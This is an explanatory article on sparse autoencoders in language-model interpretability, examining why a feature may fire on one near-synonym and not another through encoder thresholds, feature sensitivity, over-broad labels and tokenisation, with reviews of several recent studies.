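# Why sparse autoencoder features respond to some near-synonyms and not others

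## What happens when a sparse autoencoder feature fires on a word?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. It takes the list of numbers that the model holds at one point in a text and rebuilds it as a sum of a few components, called features, from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Many features respond to something a person can name. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, neuroscience and transit infrastructure inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic still uses SAEs, and its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) called them a valuable tool for studying safety-relevant behaviour in the company's models.

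Suppose a feature labeled "happiness" fires on "happy" in the sentence "She was happy to hear the news". If "glad" replaces "happy", the feature does not fire, though few readers would notice a change in meaning. This example is invented, but real features also fail to fire on some text that fits their labels. The calculation that determines whether a feature fires on a word shows how this can happen.

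### From a word to a vector

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each layer, it computes one activation vector for each token. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that much of this research uses, the vector has 768 numbers. Every occurrence of "glad" starts from the same vector, apart from information about its position. Each layer then mixes in information from earlier tokens, so "glad" soon has different vectors in "glad tidings" and "I'm so glad".

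Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested this dependence on context with 1,112 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair contain the same word, used in the same sense in half the pairs and in different senses in the other half, such as the "space" astronauts walk in and the "space" between someone's teeth. The researchers checked whether the most active SAE feature on the word was the same in both sentences. SAEs on deeper layers generally distinguished different senses more often. Synonyms are the reverse case, two words with one sense, but a feature may likewise respond to "happy" and "glad" alike in one sentence or at one layer and differently in another.

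An ordinary SAE also works on one token position at a time, so whether the happiness feature fires on "glad" depends only on the vector at "glad". Words later in the sentence can't affect that vector, because these models process text from left to right.

### Score, cutoff and sum

The basic design comes from Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Write $x$ for the activation vector. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, gives every feature $i$ a score:

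$$z_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the feature's encoder direction and $b_i$ a fixed offset. The score is high when $x$ reaches far along $w_i$. A cutoff rule then turns the score into the feature's activation $f_i$, which is zero for most features on most tokens. The second half, the decoder, adds up what remains:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i \, d_i$$

Each active feature contributes its decoder direction $d_i$, scaled by its activation, and $c$ is a constant vector. Training adjusts all these numbers over billions of tokens to make the following loss small:

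$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \, S(f)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activity with weight $\lambda$, where $S$ is either the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty) or the number of active features (an L0 penalty). More active features allow a better reconstruction, so reducing one term tends to increase the other.

The resulting dictionary has a width, which is the number of features it contains, and an L0, which is the average number active on one token. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues went up to about 34 million, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's current open collection, which covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models. For most users,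 *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends a width of 262,000 and an L0 of 30 to 60. A few dozen features therefore have to account for everything the model holds at the position of "glad", so happiness competes with the word's grammar, its place in the phrase, the topic, the tone and whatever the model is about to predict.

Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a simple encoder that computes feature scores in a single pass. Stronger methods search for the best combination of features for each vector, but the researchers avoided them partly because they might recover features that the language model itself cannot use. The drawback of the single pass is that one weighted sum determines each feature's score.

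### Where the cutoff lies

In a simplified example where vectors have only two numbers, "happy" is (1.5, 1.5), "glad" is (1.6, 0.2), and the happiness feature has encoder direction (0.8, 0.6) with no offset. "Happy" scores 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 2.1, and "glad" scores 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 1.4. The two words' vectors point in largely the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.79, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. But if the feature fires only above a cutoff of 1.6, it fires on "happy" and not on "glad".

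Sparse autoencoders commonly use one of three cutoff rules. ReLU, the rule in the original design, sets negative scores to zero and keeps positive ones, so both words pass. The L1 penalty used with it grows with the size of each activation, so training shrinks all of them, including those that should stay at full strength for an accurate reconstruction. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores on each token and discards the rest. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used it for a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. TopK needs no penalty, but a feature's cutoff depends on the other features' scores. JumpReLU gives each feature its own positive threshold, learned in training, and keeps scores above it unchanged while setting those below it to zero.

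| Rule | Score needed | Activation on "happy" | Activation on "glad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | above 0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| ReLU, offset lowered by 1.6 | above 1.6 on the old scale | 0.5 | 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1.6 | above 1.6 | 2.1 | 0 |
| TopK, k = 2, best rivals at 1.9 and 1.5 | above 1.5 | 2.1 | 0 |

With the same score of 1.4 on "glad", the feature would fire under TopK in a sentence where the second rival's score dropped to 1.3, but under JumpReLU it would not fire in either sentence.

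*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) motivates the JumpReLU threshold with a simplified example in which a feature's score is high when the feature is present and low, though not always negative, when it is absent. In this example, low positive scores are false alarms, and a threshold removes them without reducing the high scores. A score of 1.4 on "glad" is harder to interpret. It may be a false alarm or a sign that what the feature stands for is present more weakly, and the threshold cannot distinguish between the two.

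The JumpReLU loss adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active feature, however strongly it fires. Training pushes a feature's threshold towards the point where borderline firings reduce the reconstruction error by $\lambda$ on average. In the simplest case, the encoder and decoder directions are the same, have length one, and no other active feature overlaps with this one. Firing with score $s$ then lowers the squared error by $s^2$, so if $\lambda$ is 2.56, firing lowers the total loss only when the score is above 1.6. Firing on "happy" lowers the error by 4.41, which is more than the penalty, while firing on "glad" lowers it by only 1.96. The reduction for "glad" is even smaller if another active feature already reconstructs part of it.

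This calculation does not take meaning into account. The training data are activation vectors, with no list of words that belong together, so a dictionary that puts "happy" and "glad" under separate features is not penalised if the error and the number of active features are just as low. Templeton and colleagues call their own loss "only a proxy for what we actually care about", by which they mean interpretable features that explain the model's behaviour. A better loss can even come with a worse grouping of meanings. Minegishi and colleagues used a single score that combined how often a word kept the same top feature when its sense stayed the same with how often a shared top feature meant a shared sense. Plain ReLU did best, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, although the two newer rules were designed to improve the trade-off between error and sparsity. Their main experiments used GPT-2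 small, so the ranking may not hold for larger models.

### What a list of firings leaves out

The label "happiness" usually comes from a language model that has read a sample of the texts on which the feature fires. Such a sample can support one kind of claim about the feature and says very little about another. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gave the two properties names:

- Specificity is the probability that the concept is present, given that the feature fires.
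- Sensitivity is the probability that the feature fires, given that the concept is present.

Machine-learning researchers usually call specificity in this sense precision, and they call sensitivity recall. In statistics, "specificity" instead means the probability that a detector does not fire when the concept is absent. Suppose a collection of texts contains 400 expressions of happiness, and the feature fires 100 times, 96 of them on those expressions. Its specificity is 96 per cent (96 of 100 firings) and its sensitivity is 24 per cent (96 of 400 expressions). Anyone who looks only at the 100 firings will find the label convincing, because they won't see the 304 expressions the feature missed.

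Templeton and colleagues measured the first property by having Claude 3 Opus grade roughly 1,000 activations of each of four features against the feature's proposed interpretation. The strong activations fitted it closely. The second property is harder to measure because someone must first find texts in which a possibly vague concept occurs, whether or not the feature fired on them. This property affects how far findings about a feature generalize. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a feature for harmful requests. If the feature fires on all such requests, studying its role can show how the model handles them in general, but if it fires on only a few, the findings apply only to those few.

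Whether a feature has missed a word also depends on whether we compare the feature with its label or with the examples that activate it. Gao and colleagues describe a neuron from earlier work that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and for which the explanation "stop" scored highly. Judged by that explanation, the neuron misses nearly every "stop" in English, though it misses nothing when judged by what it fires on. Tian and colleagues therefore leave labels out of their measurement. They give a language model the activating examples, have it write similar texts, and count how many of those make the feature fire. When they added automated descriptions to the prompt in early trials, the new texts activated the feature less often, and they suspect that the descriptions were sometimes too general. By their measure, a feature that doesn't fire on "glad" has missed it only if "glad"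 resembles what the feature does fire on.

### Why two near-synonyms can have different vectors

Edmonds and Hirst (2002) argue in *Near-Synonymy and Lexical Choice* that absolute synonyms, which a writer could exchange in any context without changing truth, effect or meaning, are rare if they exist at all. The closest candidates are technical terms and regional variants such as "groundhog" and "woodchuck". Most synonyms are near-synonyms, words or phrases that can often replace each other but differ in register, strength, connotation or the words they usually appear with. "Inebriated" is more formal than "drunk", "annihilate" is more forceful than "ruin", and "skinny" is less kind than "slim". "Daunting task" sounds natural, but "daunting job" sounds odd. There are enough of these differences to fill reference books. Inkpen and Hirst, in *Building and Using a Lexical Knowledge Base of Near-Synonym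 Differences*, took data from one that explains the distinctions within 909 groups of words.

Keeping such differences helps a language model predict the next token, which is what it is trained to do. "Birthday" is a likely word after "happy" and a very unlikely one after "glad". If the two words had identical vectors at the last layer, the model would make identical predictions after both, and one set would be wrong. Edmonds and Hirst class differences in collocation, meaning which words a word usually appears with, as independent of what the word means. They note that one could argue for calling two words that differ only in collocation absolute synonyms, but even such a pair could have distinct vectors in a model.

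Edmonds and Hirst describe a word's meaning as a core that it shares with its near-synonyms plus a set of differences from them. They developed this scheme for a lexicon for text-generation software, but it also fits the two-number example. The first numbers of "happy" and "glad", 1.5 and 1.6, are nearly equal and could stand for the core, while the second numbers, 1.5 and 0.2, hold the difference. A feature with encoder direction (1, 0) would score the words 1.5 and 1.6 and hardly distinguish them. The happiness feature's direction also gives some weight to the second number, so "glad" scores below the cutoff.

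Researchers have offered, or the mechanism itself suggests, six explanations for a silence of this kind:

- The label may be too broad, so that the feature tracks something narrower than happiness and "glad" was never part of it.
- Tokenisation may break one word into pieces while its near-synonym stays whole, which leaves no single position with the same information.
- The missed word may be too rare in the training text for its coverage to lower the loss by much.
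- A large dictionary may split the meaning among several narrow features, one of which fires on "happy" and another on "glad".
- A broad happiness feature may exist and yet skip "glad" through absorption, because a narrower feature active there already carries the broad one's direction.
- The word may point the right way and simply score too low to clear the firing cutoff.

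## How often do features miss text with the same meaning?

In July 2024, Anthropic published an early count of how often features miss relevant text, in the note that defined specificity and sensitivity. The researchers took four features that *Scaling Monosemanticity* had described at length, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. They then searched for text about each concept, whether or not the feature had fired on it.

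### Features checked against a topic

For each concept, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the relevance of 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens from 0 to 10. In a preliminary check, different versions of Claude mostly agreed with one another and with the researchers' reading of samples. A feature counted as detecting its concept if it fired on any token in a snippet, which is a lenient rule. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to test. The other three features did not fire on most snippets about their concepts, even those that Claude and the human readers judged highly relevant.

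The brain-science feature missed a passage Claude had rated 10, about how scar tissue stops axons, the long fibres of nerve cells, from growing. The transit feature missed an online discussion of ring roads and tunnel-boring machines, and the tourism feature missed a description of Angkor Wat, both rated 9. These are gaps in topic coverage rather than missed synonyms in the strict sense, since "axon" is not another word for "brain". A reader who knows only a feature's label will therefore be wrong about many of the places where it fires.

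In the same note, the researchers looked at tokens that the brain-science feature had missed and found another feature that tended to fire very close to the word "brain" in varied contexts. The brain-science feature often did not fire there. The most obvious word for a feature's label can therefore belong mainly to a different feature. By analogy, a feature labeled "happiness" might fire on discussions of well-being but not on the word "happy".

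The researchers also counted how many snippets rated 9 or above each feature in the dictionary fired on. The three features they had started from ranked in the top 0.1 to 10 per cent, well below the best. But the features that fired on the most snippets were often worse matches for the concept. The top feature for brain science seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on human subjects, which may or may not concern the brain, and nobody could interpret the top feature for transit. Tourist attractions were the only concept for which a feature fired on every snippet rated 9 or above. That feature responded to the history of such places, and it began to miss snippets when the researchers lowered the rating threshold.

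Anthropic's researchers suggest that families of features cover a topic together, with each feature responding to a different kind of passage. But they could not account for every clear case of a concept by combining interpretable features, and they left open whether the dictionary lacks part of what the model represents. Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Three features from one model, chosen because they made good illustrations, also can't show how often features in general miss text with the same meaning.

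### Features checked against their own examples

Tian and colleagues applied their label-free measure to thousands of features. In full, the method has four steps:

1. Search 2 million tokens of text for places where the feature fires, and keep 15 examples: the 10 strongest, plus 5 drawn at random with a preference for stronger firings. Each example includes the ten tokens on either side of the activating one.
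2. Give these examples, with the activating tokens marked, to the language model GPT-4.1-mini and have it write ten new texts of the same kind.
3. Run the new texts through the original model and the SAE, and record whether the feature fires.
4. Divide the number of new texts on which it fires by the total. The result is the feature's sensitivity.

In the paper's illustration, a feature fires on "watermelon" in sentences about an expensive Japanese variety and an eating record. The feature should also fire on "watermelon" in the new texts, which mention a sorbet recipe and a pregnant woman's cravings.

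The main sample came from a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features and an L0 of 107, trained on a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The researchers drew 10,000 features, of which 2,061 passed two filters, and most of those had high sensitivity. Of the 2,061, 1,347 also scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test of interpretability, but 82 of those, or 6 per cent, had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. Twenty-three had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less, which means they missed at least eight in ten similar texts even though their examples looked clear to a reader.

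With only ten texts per feature, the scores are imprecise. If the texts were independent of one another, a feature that fires on 80 per cent of similar text in the long run would still score 0.5 or less about 3 per cent of the time. Some of the 82 features may fire on similar text more often than their scores indicate, but chance alone can hardly explain the 23.

The result also depends on whether the new texts resemble the old ones. To check, the researchers had people compare single texts with a feature's activating examples without knowing where each text came from. The annotators rated 79 per cent of 62 missed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83 per cent of 24 real activating texts, and rated only one missed text unrelated. They rated all 16 texts written for some other feature unrelated or weakly related, so they were paying attention to whether a text matched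 the examples. GPT-4.1-mini had not simply copied the examples when it wrote the new texts. A new text and an activating example shared five or more consecutive tokens in 3.1 per cent of pairs, slightly less often than two activating examples did.

The target word's position explains some of the misses. About 30 per cent of the new texts had five or fewer tokens before the word that should have activated the feature, and misses were more common in these texts. Eight of the interpretable features had a sensitivity of exactly zero, and the researchers suspect that three of them scored zero because the texts began with the target word. The model has no earlier context to mix into the word's vector at that position.

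Interpretability correlated only weakly with sensitivity (0.24), and firing frequency was almost uncorrelated with it (−0.06). The second figure covers only features that fire fairly often, because the filters had already removed the rest.

### Wider dictionaries and the features left out

Tian and colleagues then compared 29 Gemma Scope SAEs trained on the same layer, with an average of about 20 to 200 active features per token (L0). The average feature missed 6–8 per cent of similar texts in SAEs with 65,000 features and 13–15 per cent in those with a million. Among SAEs with the same number of features, those with a higher L0 missed slightly fewer. Both trends remained after the researchers reweighted the features so that every SAE had the same mix of common and rare ones.

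Wider dictionaries also had lower sensitivity in SAEBench, a benchmark collection of smaller SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. With L0 near 80, this held for all seven SAE variants in the collection, including Matryoshka SAEs, which were designed to ease the problems of large dictionaries. The original ReLU design had the lowest sensitivity on Gemma and was among the lowest on Pythia. But the differences are small, with the averages for every group of SAEs in the collection between 0.978 and 0.987 after filtering.

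The filters raised those averages considerably. A feature had to fire at least 15 times in 2 million tokens, which excludes features for rare things. It also had to fire on at least 90 per cent of its own examples after the researchers cut them to about 20 tokens. The second filter removed 51 per cent of the features in the Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 features and 79 per cent in those with a million. In SAEBench, average sensitivity was 0.830 before that filter and 0.983 after it.

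The second filter is there to exclude features that need more context than a short extract provides. A feature for sarcasm, for example, might need a whole paragraph before it fires, so its silence on a short extract would be due to missing context. The unfiltered figure of 0.830 mixes failures of this kind with real misses, while the filtered figure describes the features that depend least on context. Neither figure is the sensitivity of a typical feature, because the sample leans towards simpler features, as the researchers acknowledge, and many of these probably respond to a particular word or short phrase.

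A feature can score a perfect 1.0 on this test without ever firing on a synonym. Tian and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1-mini to preserve any trait that all the examples share and to avoid kinds of variation that the examples don't show. If a feature fires only on "happy", all 15 examples contain "happy", and the new texts should contain it too. The test would include "glad" only if the examples already varied in their choice of word. The score therefore measures how reliably a feature fires within its own pattern, and a feature that fails at this is unlikely to do better on synonyms.

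### A narrow feature or a broad label?

Anthropic's features missed most of the relevant text when checked against a topic, while most of the features that Tian and colleagues kept missed little when each was checked against its own examples. The studies used different models and selected features differently, so the gap has more than one cause. But one would expect a large gap if many features respond fairly reliably to one narrow thing and have labels that describe something wider.

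If a "flower" feature fires on a description of one kind of flower and not another, either the feature doesn't capture the concept precisely or the people who named it weren't precise enough. Anthropic's researchers described this ambiguity in August 2024. To find out how serious the problem was, they had Claude write pairs of sentences that were as alike as possible except that only one involved a given concept, such as sarcasm or the taste of coffee. When a feature fired on one sentence of a pair, they showed Claude other examples of text that the feature fired on and had it guess which sentence in the pair had made it fire. Wrong guesses show that people or models can't predict the feature from its examples, but they don't show why, because an erratic feature and a misread one both lead to wrong guesses.

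Feature labels are likely to be too broad because the model that writes them is usually given only passages in which the feature fires, often those where it fires most strongly. Suppose it is given ten passages and all of them contain "happy". The labels "the word 'happy'", "happiness" and "positive emotions" then fit equally well. A passage containing "glad" in which the feature didn't fire would rule out the last two, but the procedure never looks for such passages. The model has to choose how general to make the label, and a topic is the kind of answer people expect. A later check may also miss the error. In this check, a second model typically uses the label to predict how strongly the feature fires on further passages. If the feature also fires in those passages, a label that is too broad will do well.

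*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) contains two cases that happen to involve near-synonyms. Both concern labels on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts activating examples and automatic labels for many SAEs. One feature is labeled "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but the token that activates it most is consistently "forever", across many contexts. Another is labeled "energetic social activities and atmospheres", but its strongest token is consistently "lively", whether the text describes a debate, a place or a piece of music. Anyone who relied on the first label would expect the feature to fire on "eternal" and might count it as a miss if it didn't. An alternative method, in which a language model describes the feature's decoder direction without reading any examples, produced the labels "forever" and "lively atmosphere". The evidence covers only the strongest token, so the first feature may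 still fire weakly on "eternal".

Tian and colleagues suspected that over-general descriptions had lowered the hit rate in their early trials, and the first of these labels shows how that could happen. A model that sees only examples containing "forever" has little reason to write "eternal". If it also sees a description such as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", it is more likely to write "eternal", and the feature may not respond to that word. The researchers did not publish the size of the drop, which would have given a rough idea of how much broader a typical label is than the feature it describes.

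Labels can also be too narrow. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) describes a GPT-2 feature whose Neuronpedia label is "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". It fires on 47.5 per cent of all inputs in that study, including sentences with "foot", "church" and "cell". If such a feature fires on "huge" and not on "enormous", the label does not help explain why, because the feature does not track intensifying words.

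### Labels revised by experiment

A labelling system that can run experiments can test how broad a label should be instead of guessing. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built around the language model GPT-5. It reads the ten strongest examples for a feature and proposes several explanations. For each explanation, it writes a test sentence, runs it through the model being studied and measures how strongly the feature fires. It then accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or tries another sentence. It repeats this until every explanation is settled or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. The instructions call for at least one explanation about what should *not* activate the feature, which provides evidence that ordinary labelling lacks.

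In the examples Han and colleagues print, testing tends to narrow the label. Neuronpedia labeled one feature of Qwen3-4B, a model from Alibaba, as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". The feature did not activate when the system tested "won't" and "don't", so the system narrowed the label to "can't". This feature belongs to a transcoder, which is closely related to an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input. For a feature of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the original label was land-based contexts such as habitats, ecosystems and animals. Tests showed that the feature responds to the token "terrestrial" and, less strongly, to fragments of that word. It also fired weakly on "aquatic" when that word was in a list with "terrestrial".

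A third case shows that one feature can also respond to different words with related meanings. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature for locks in computer code fired on Python's "RLock", C++'s "mutex" and Java's "synchronized", which all name ways of stopping two parts of a program from interfering with each other. It did not fire on "He turned the lock on the door", which uses the everyday sense of "lock".

To compare Neuronpedia's labels with the revised ones, Han and colleagues had a language model write sentences from each label alone. They measured the share of sentences on which the feature reached at least half its strongest activation in the original examples. The table gives this share for Neuronpedia's labels first, then for the revised ones.

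| Layer | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 → 0.59 | 0.22 → 0.54 | 0.75 → 0.97 |
| 7 | 0.57 → 0.77 | 0.25 → 0.54 | 0.30 → 0.80 |
| 11 | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.12 → 0.23 | 0.36 → 0.56 |
| 23 | 0.12 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.28 | 0.28 → 0.56 |

Averaged over the twelve entries, the share rises from 0.30 to 0.59. The features did not change, so the whole improvement comes from better labels, and much of the apparent insensitivity was a fault in the original labels. The correlation between the activations a model predicts from the label and the real ones improves much less, from a range of 0.52–0.70 to 0.65–0.83. This fits the bias described above, since a label that is too broad causes more errors when someone writes new text from it than when someone uses it to predict activations on existing examples.

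These numbers don't measure sensitivity, because a feature that fires at 40 per cent of its top strength still counts as a failure. Each entry also covers only ten features, 120 in all. Even with the revised labels, some of the sentences written from them fail to activate the feature strongly, especially in the later layers of Qwen3-4B, where about three-quarters fail. The experiment doesn't show whether those labels are still wrong or the features respond unreliably even to the concepts they represent.

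### The missing experiment on synonyms

No one appears to have published an experiment that replaces a word with a near-synonym in many sentences and counts the SAE features that stop firing. The benchmark from Minegishi and colleagues covers only the reverse case, where the same word has different meanings. Studies of other changes to a sentence show what a synonym experiment would have to control for.

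The closest experiment to a synonym test is in *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026). The researchers put single words into the sentence "This is a ___." and recorded which features fired on each word. For each pair of words, they divided the number of shared features by the number active on either word. The words came from psychological studies in which people rated how typical members are of a category, such as how typical a hawk or a penguin is as a bird. For most categories, the overlap between a member and the category name was unrelated to these ratings. It followed the similarity of the model's activation vectors more closely. If the same holds for synonyms, two words will share features to the extent that the model represents them alike, and readers' judgments of whether they mean the same will predict the overlap poorly. But members of a category are not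 synonyms, and the main results come from a very small model, Gemma 3 270M, although the researchers report broadly similar trends in models of up to 27 billion parameters.

In their second experiment, they added compatible adjectives to a noun, turning "shovel" into "yellow shovel", and checked which of the features active on the noun alone were still active on it. Typically, 20 to 60 per cent of those features were no longer active, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The share grew as they added more adjectives.

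Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, swapped words in prompts across 27 SAEs and eight models, though not to test synonyms. They made small changes to 1,000 short prompts such as "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater", for instance replacing "Maya" with "Olivia". They then read the features at the end of a phrase that all versions of the prompt shared. On average, 13.3 per cent of the features active there became inactive after a word swap, compared with 18.7 per cent after extra punctuation and 46.9 per cent after an added sentence on an unrelated subject. Replacing one word can therefore deactivate features at another, unchanged word. These figures don't directly measure how features respond to synonyms, because the replacement words had different meanings and the features were read at an unchanged phrase.

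Suppose someone replaced "happy" with "glad" and found that 40 per cent of the features active on "happy" were inactive on "glad". That figure would mean little by itself, because adding an adjective to a sentence can have an effect of that size on a word that has not changed. It would need to be compared with the results for "happy" in a slightly different sentence and for an unrelated adjective, such as "tall", in the same position. The closer the figure is to the first result and the further it is from the second, the more the features respond to the near-synonyms as one meaning. The inactive features would also need sorting, because some probably represent the word "happy" itself or the likelihood that "birthday" comes next, and those should not fire on "glad".

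Experiments with paraphrases can show that a feature is unstable when someone rewrites a text without changing its meaning. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports such losses in TopK SAEs, mainly among rare features. But these experiments can't isolate the effect of replacing one word with a near-synonym, because a paraphrase usually changes several words and their order at once. If the feature stops firing, the cause may be the new word, its new context, or the loss of another word that had been activating the feature. If the feature keeps firing, it may be responding to a different word. Generated text of the kind that Tian and colleagues used has the opposite weakness, because it tends to keep the word whose replacement is in question.

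## Does tokenisation explain why one synonym is missed?

Before a language model processes a text, a tokeniser splits it into entries from a fixed vocabulary. It may keep one near-synonym whole and split another into three pieces. Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which builds the vocabulary by repeatedly merging character sequences that often occur together. The tokeniser therefore tends to keep frequent words whole and split rare ones.

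### What reaches the model

Tokenisers often split words without regard to the parts that carry meaning. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "unhappiness", which may be split into "un", "h" and "appiness". Llama 2, an open model from Meta, splits "directing" more sensibly into "direct" and "ing". Spaces and capitals can also change the token. In many vocabularies a token includes the space before the word, so "glad" in mid-sentence and "glad" straight after a quotation mark are separate entries, and "Glad" is another.

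An SAE scores each token of "unhappiness" separately. At "un", the model has not yet processed the rest of the word, which could still be "unable" or "unlikely", so a feature for sadness should not fire there. The whole word is available only at "appiness", and only once the model has carried information from "un" and "h" to that position. Anyone who checks the feature only at the first token will record a miss, even if the feature is good.

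Shared endings cause a different problem. Many English words can end in the token "ing". Until the model mixes in information from earlier positions, a feature can respond to that token but can't distinguish "directing" from any other word that ends in it.

### How the model rebuilds a split word

Researchers call this rebuilding detokenisation. To study it, Kaplan and colleagues took words that Llama 2 normally reads as one token and randomly cut them into two to five pieces. At each of the 32 layers, they checked which vocabulary entry the vector at the last piece most resembled. From layer 8 it was usually the original word, and the share of words recovered peaked at more than 80 per cent in layer 15. When a typing error had caused the split, the share reached only about 40 per cent.

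Words that the tokeniser always splits needed a different test because they have no vocabulary entry of their own. The researchers inserted the vector from the word's last piece into a new prompt, where they asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2 wrote the right word in 64 per cent of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how the rebuilding works. They also split whole words artificially, but arranged them in pairs with one piece in common. Llama 2 recovers "poor" well from "po" and "or", for example, but recovers "error" badly from "err" and "or". The researchers copied the output of one component from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the final vector moved towards the successful word. Most of the work takes place in the model's second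 layer, in two steps:

1. Attention, which moves information between positions, adds a weak signal from the first piece to the vector at the last piece. In pairs that differ in their first piece, copying this signal closed 53 per cent of the gap between failure and success.
2. The layer's feed-forward network, which works on each position separately, combines the signal with what is already there. In pairs that differ in their last piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", copying its output also closed 53 per cent of the gap.

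Models need more layers to rebuild longer words, but Llama 2 mostly rebuilt even words in six pieces within the first fifth of its layers. Across twelve models, rebuilding took 1 to 5 layers in those with rotary position encoding, such as Llama 2, and 5 to 10 in those that learn a separate vector for each position. GPT-2 small belongs to the second group and has only 12 layers, so rebuilding may take up many of them, though the smallest models in the study were somewhat larger.

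The process can also fail. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 makes nearly the same predictions as for the whole word. But when it is split into "advance" and "d", which looks like the more natural division, the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word such as "draft" or "diet".

Busigin and Pinter measured success by the cosine similarity between the vectors for the split word and the whole word near the end of the model. "Folder" scored 0.94 and "food" 0.51. Suppose, as a simplification, that an SAE feature's encoder direction points exactly along the whole word's vector, both vectors have the same length, and the whole word scores 2.1 against a threshold of 1.6, as "happy" did in the earlier example. A split word with a similarity of 0.94 would score 1.97 and still activate the feature, but one with a similarity of 0.51 would score only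 1.07, which is below the threshold. Real features usually align with only part of a word's vector, so the actual loss could be larger or smaller.

Experiments that split words the tokeniser normally keeps whole probably overstate the risk that a feature will miss a word because it is split. A model is rarely trained on "food" as "fo" and "od", whereas its tokeniser splits a word like "unhappiness" the same way almost every time. Busigin and Pinter could not test words that are normally split, because their method needs a whole-word vector for comparison.

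### Features that follow one token

Some features follow a particular word even when the tokeniser leaves it whole. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched for them among 3.9 million features from six models. They looked at the 20 tokens that activated each feature most strongly and called it a single-token feature if it met three conditions:

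- The second-strongest activation was at least 30 per cent below the strongest.
- One word filled at least 60 per cent of the 20 places.
- The token was a complete word, with the mark that shows a word's beginning.

Capitalised and inflected forms counted as the same word, so a feature that fired on "happy", "Happy" and "happier" could qualify, but one that fired equally on "happy" and "glad" could not.

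Only 364 features in GPT-2 small met all three conditions, and 91 per cent of these were in the first layer. The published figure of 1.48 per cent is 364 divided by the 24,576 features of a single layer. Across all 12 layers, the share is 0.12 per cent. Without the complete-word condition the count rises to 4,227, so features tied to word fragments, punctuation and other such tokens outnumber those tied to complete words by more than ten to one.

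By the same measure, the share falls to 0.47 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. The test found almost none in Llama Scope, a collection of SAEs for a Llama model, but a conversion from TopK to JumpReLU had changed the activations it relies on. A second method, which compares decoder directions with the model's token vectors, found 2,872 there. The counts therefore depend heavily on the detection method. The features do affect the model's output, since deleting one significantly lowered the score for its token in 178 of 208 combinations of layer and SAE.

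Features of this kind can be expected not to fire on a near-synonym. But they are rare under this strict definition, especially after the first layer, so they can explain only a few of the misses in SAEs trained on middle layers. Two other research groups believe that dependence on word form is much more widespread, and they attribute it to how SAEs are trained.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues argue in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that ordinary SAEs often learn local, token-specific features because they treat every token as an isolated example. One Gemma Scope feature, for instance, has the label "the phrase 'The' at the start of sentences". In their alternative, an extra loss term encourages a fifth of the dictionary's features to respond similarly to neighbouring tokens and differently to tokens from other texts.

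The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the features active in exam questions to predict a question's subject, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. The temporal SAE did clearly better than two ordinary designs on the first two tasks and about as well on the third. In Gemma 2 2B, its reserved features also changed less from token to token, scoring 0.10 on the researchers' measure, compared with 0.13 for a BatchTopK SAE and 0.15 for the corresponding part of a Matryoshka SAE. When the researchers replaced the contrast between texts with a plain penalty on change, accuracy in a smaller model fell by 7 points for subject and 10 points for question.

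All these SAEs were trained on the same model's vectors, so the differences come from the training objective. But the subject of an exam question is a much broader kind of meaning than the one "happy" and "glad" share. A feature for European history that stays active through a whole paragraph fires on commas as well as "treaty", so it is almost designed to ignore word choice. The experiment doesn't show whether a happiness feature would start to fire on "glad".

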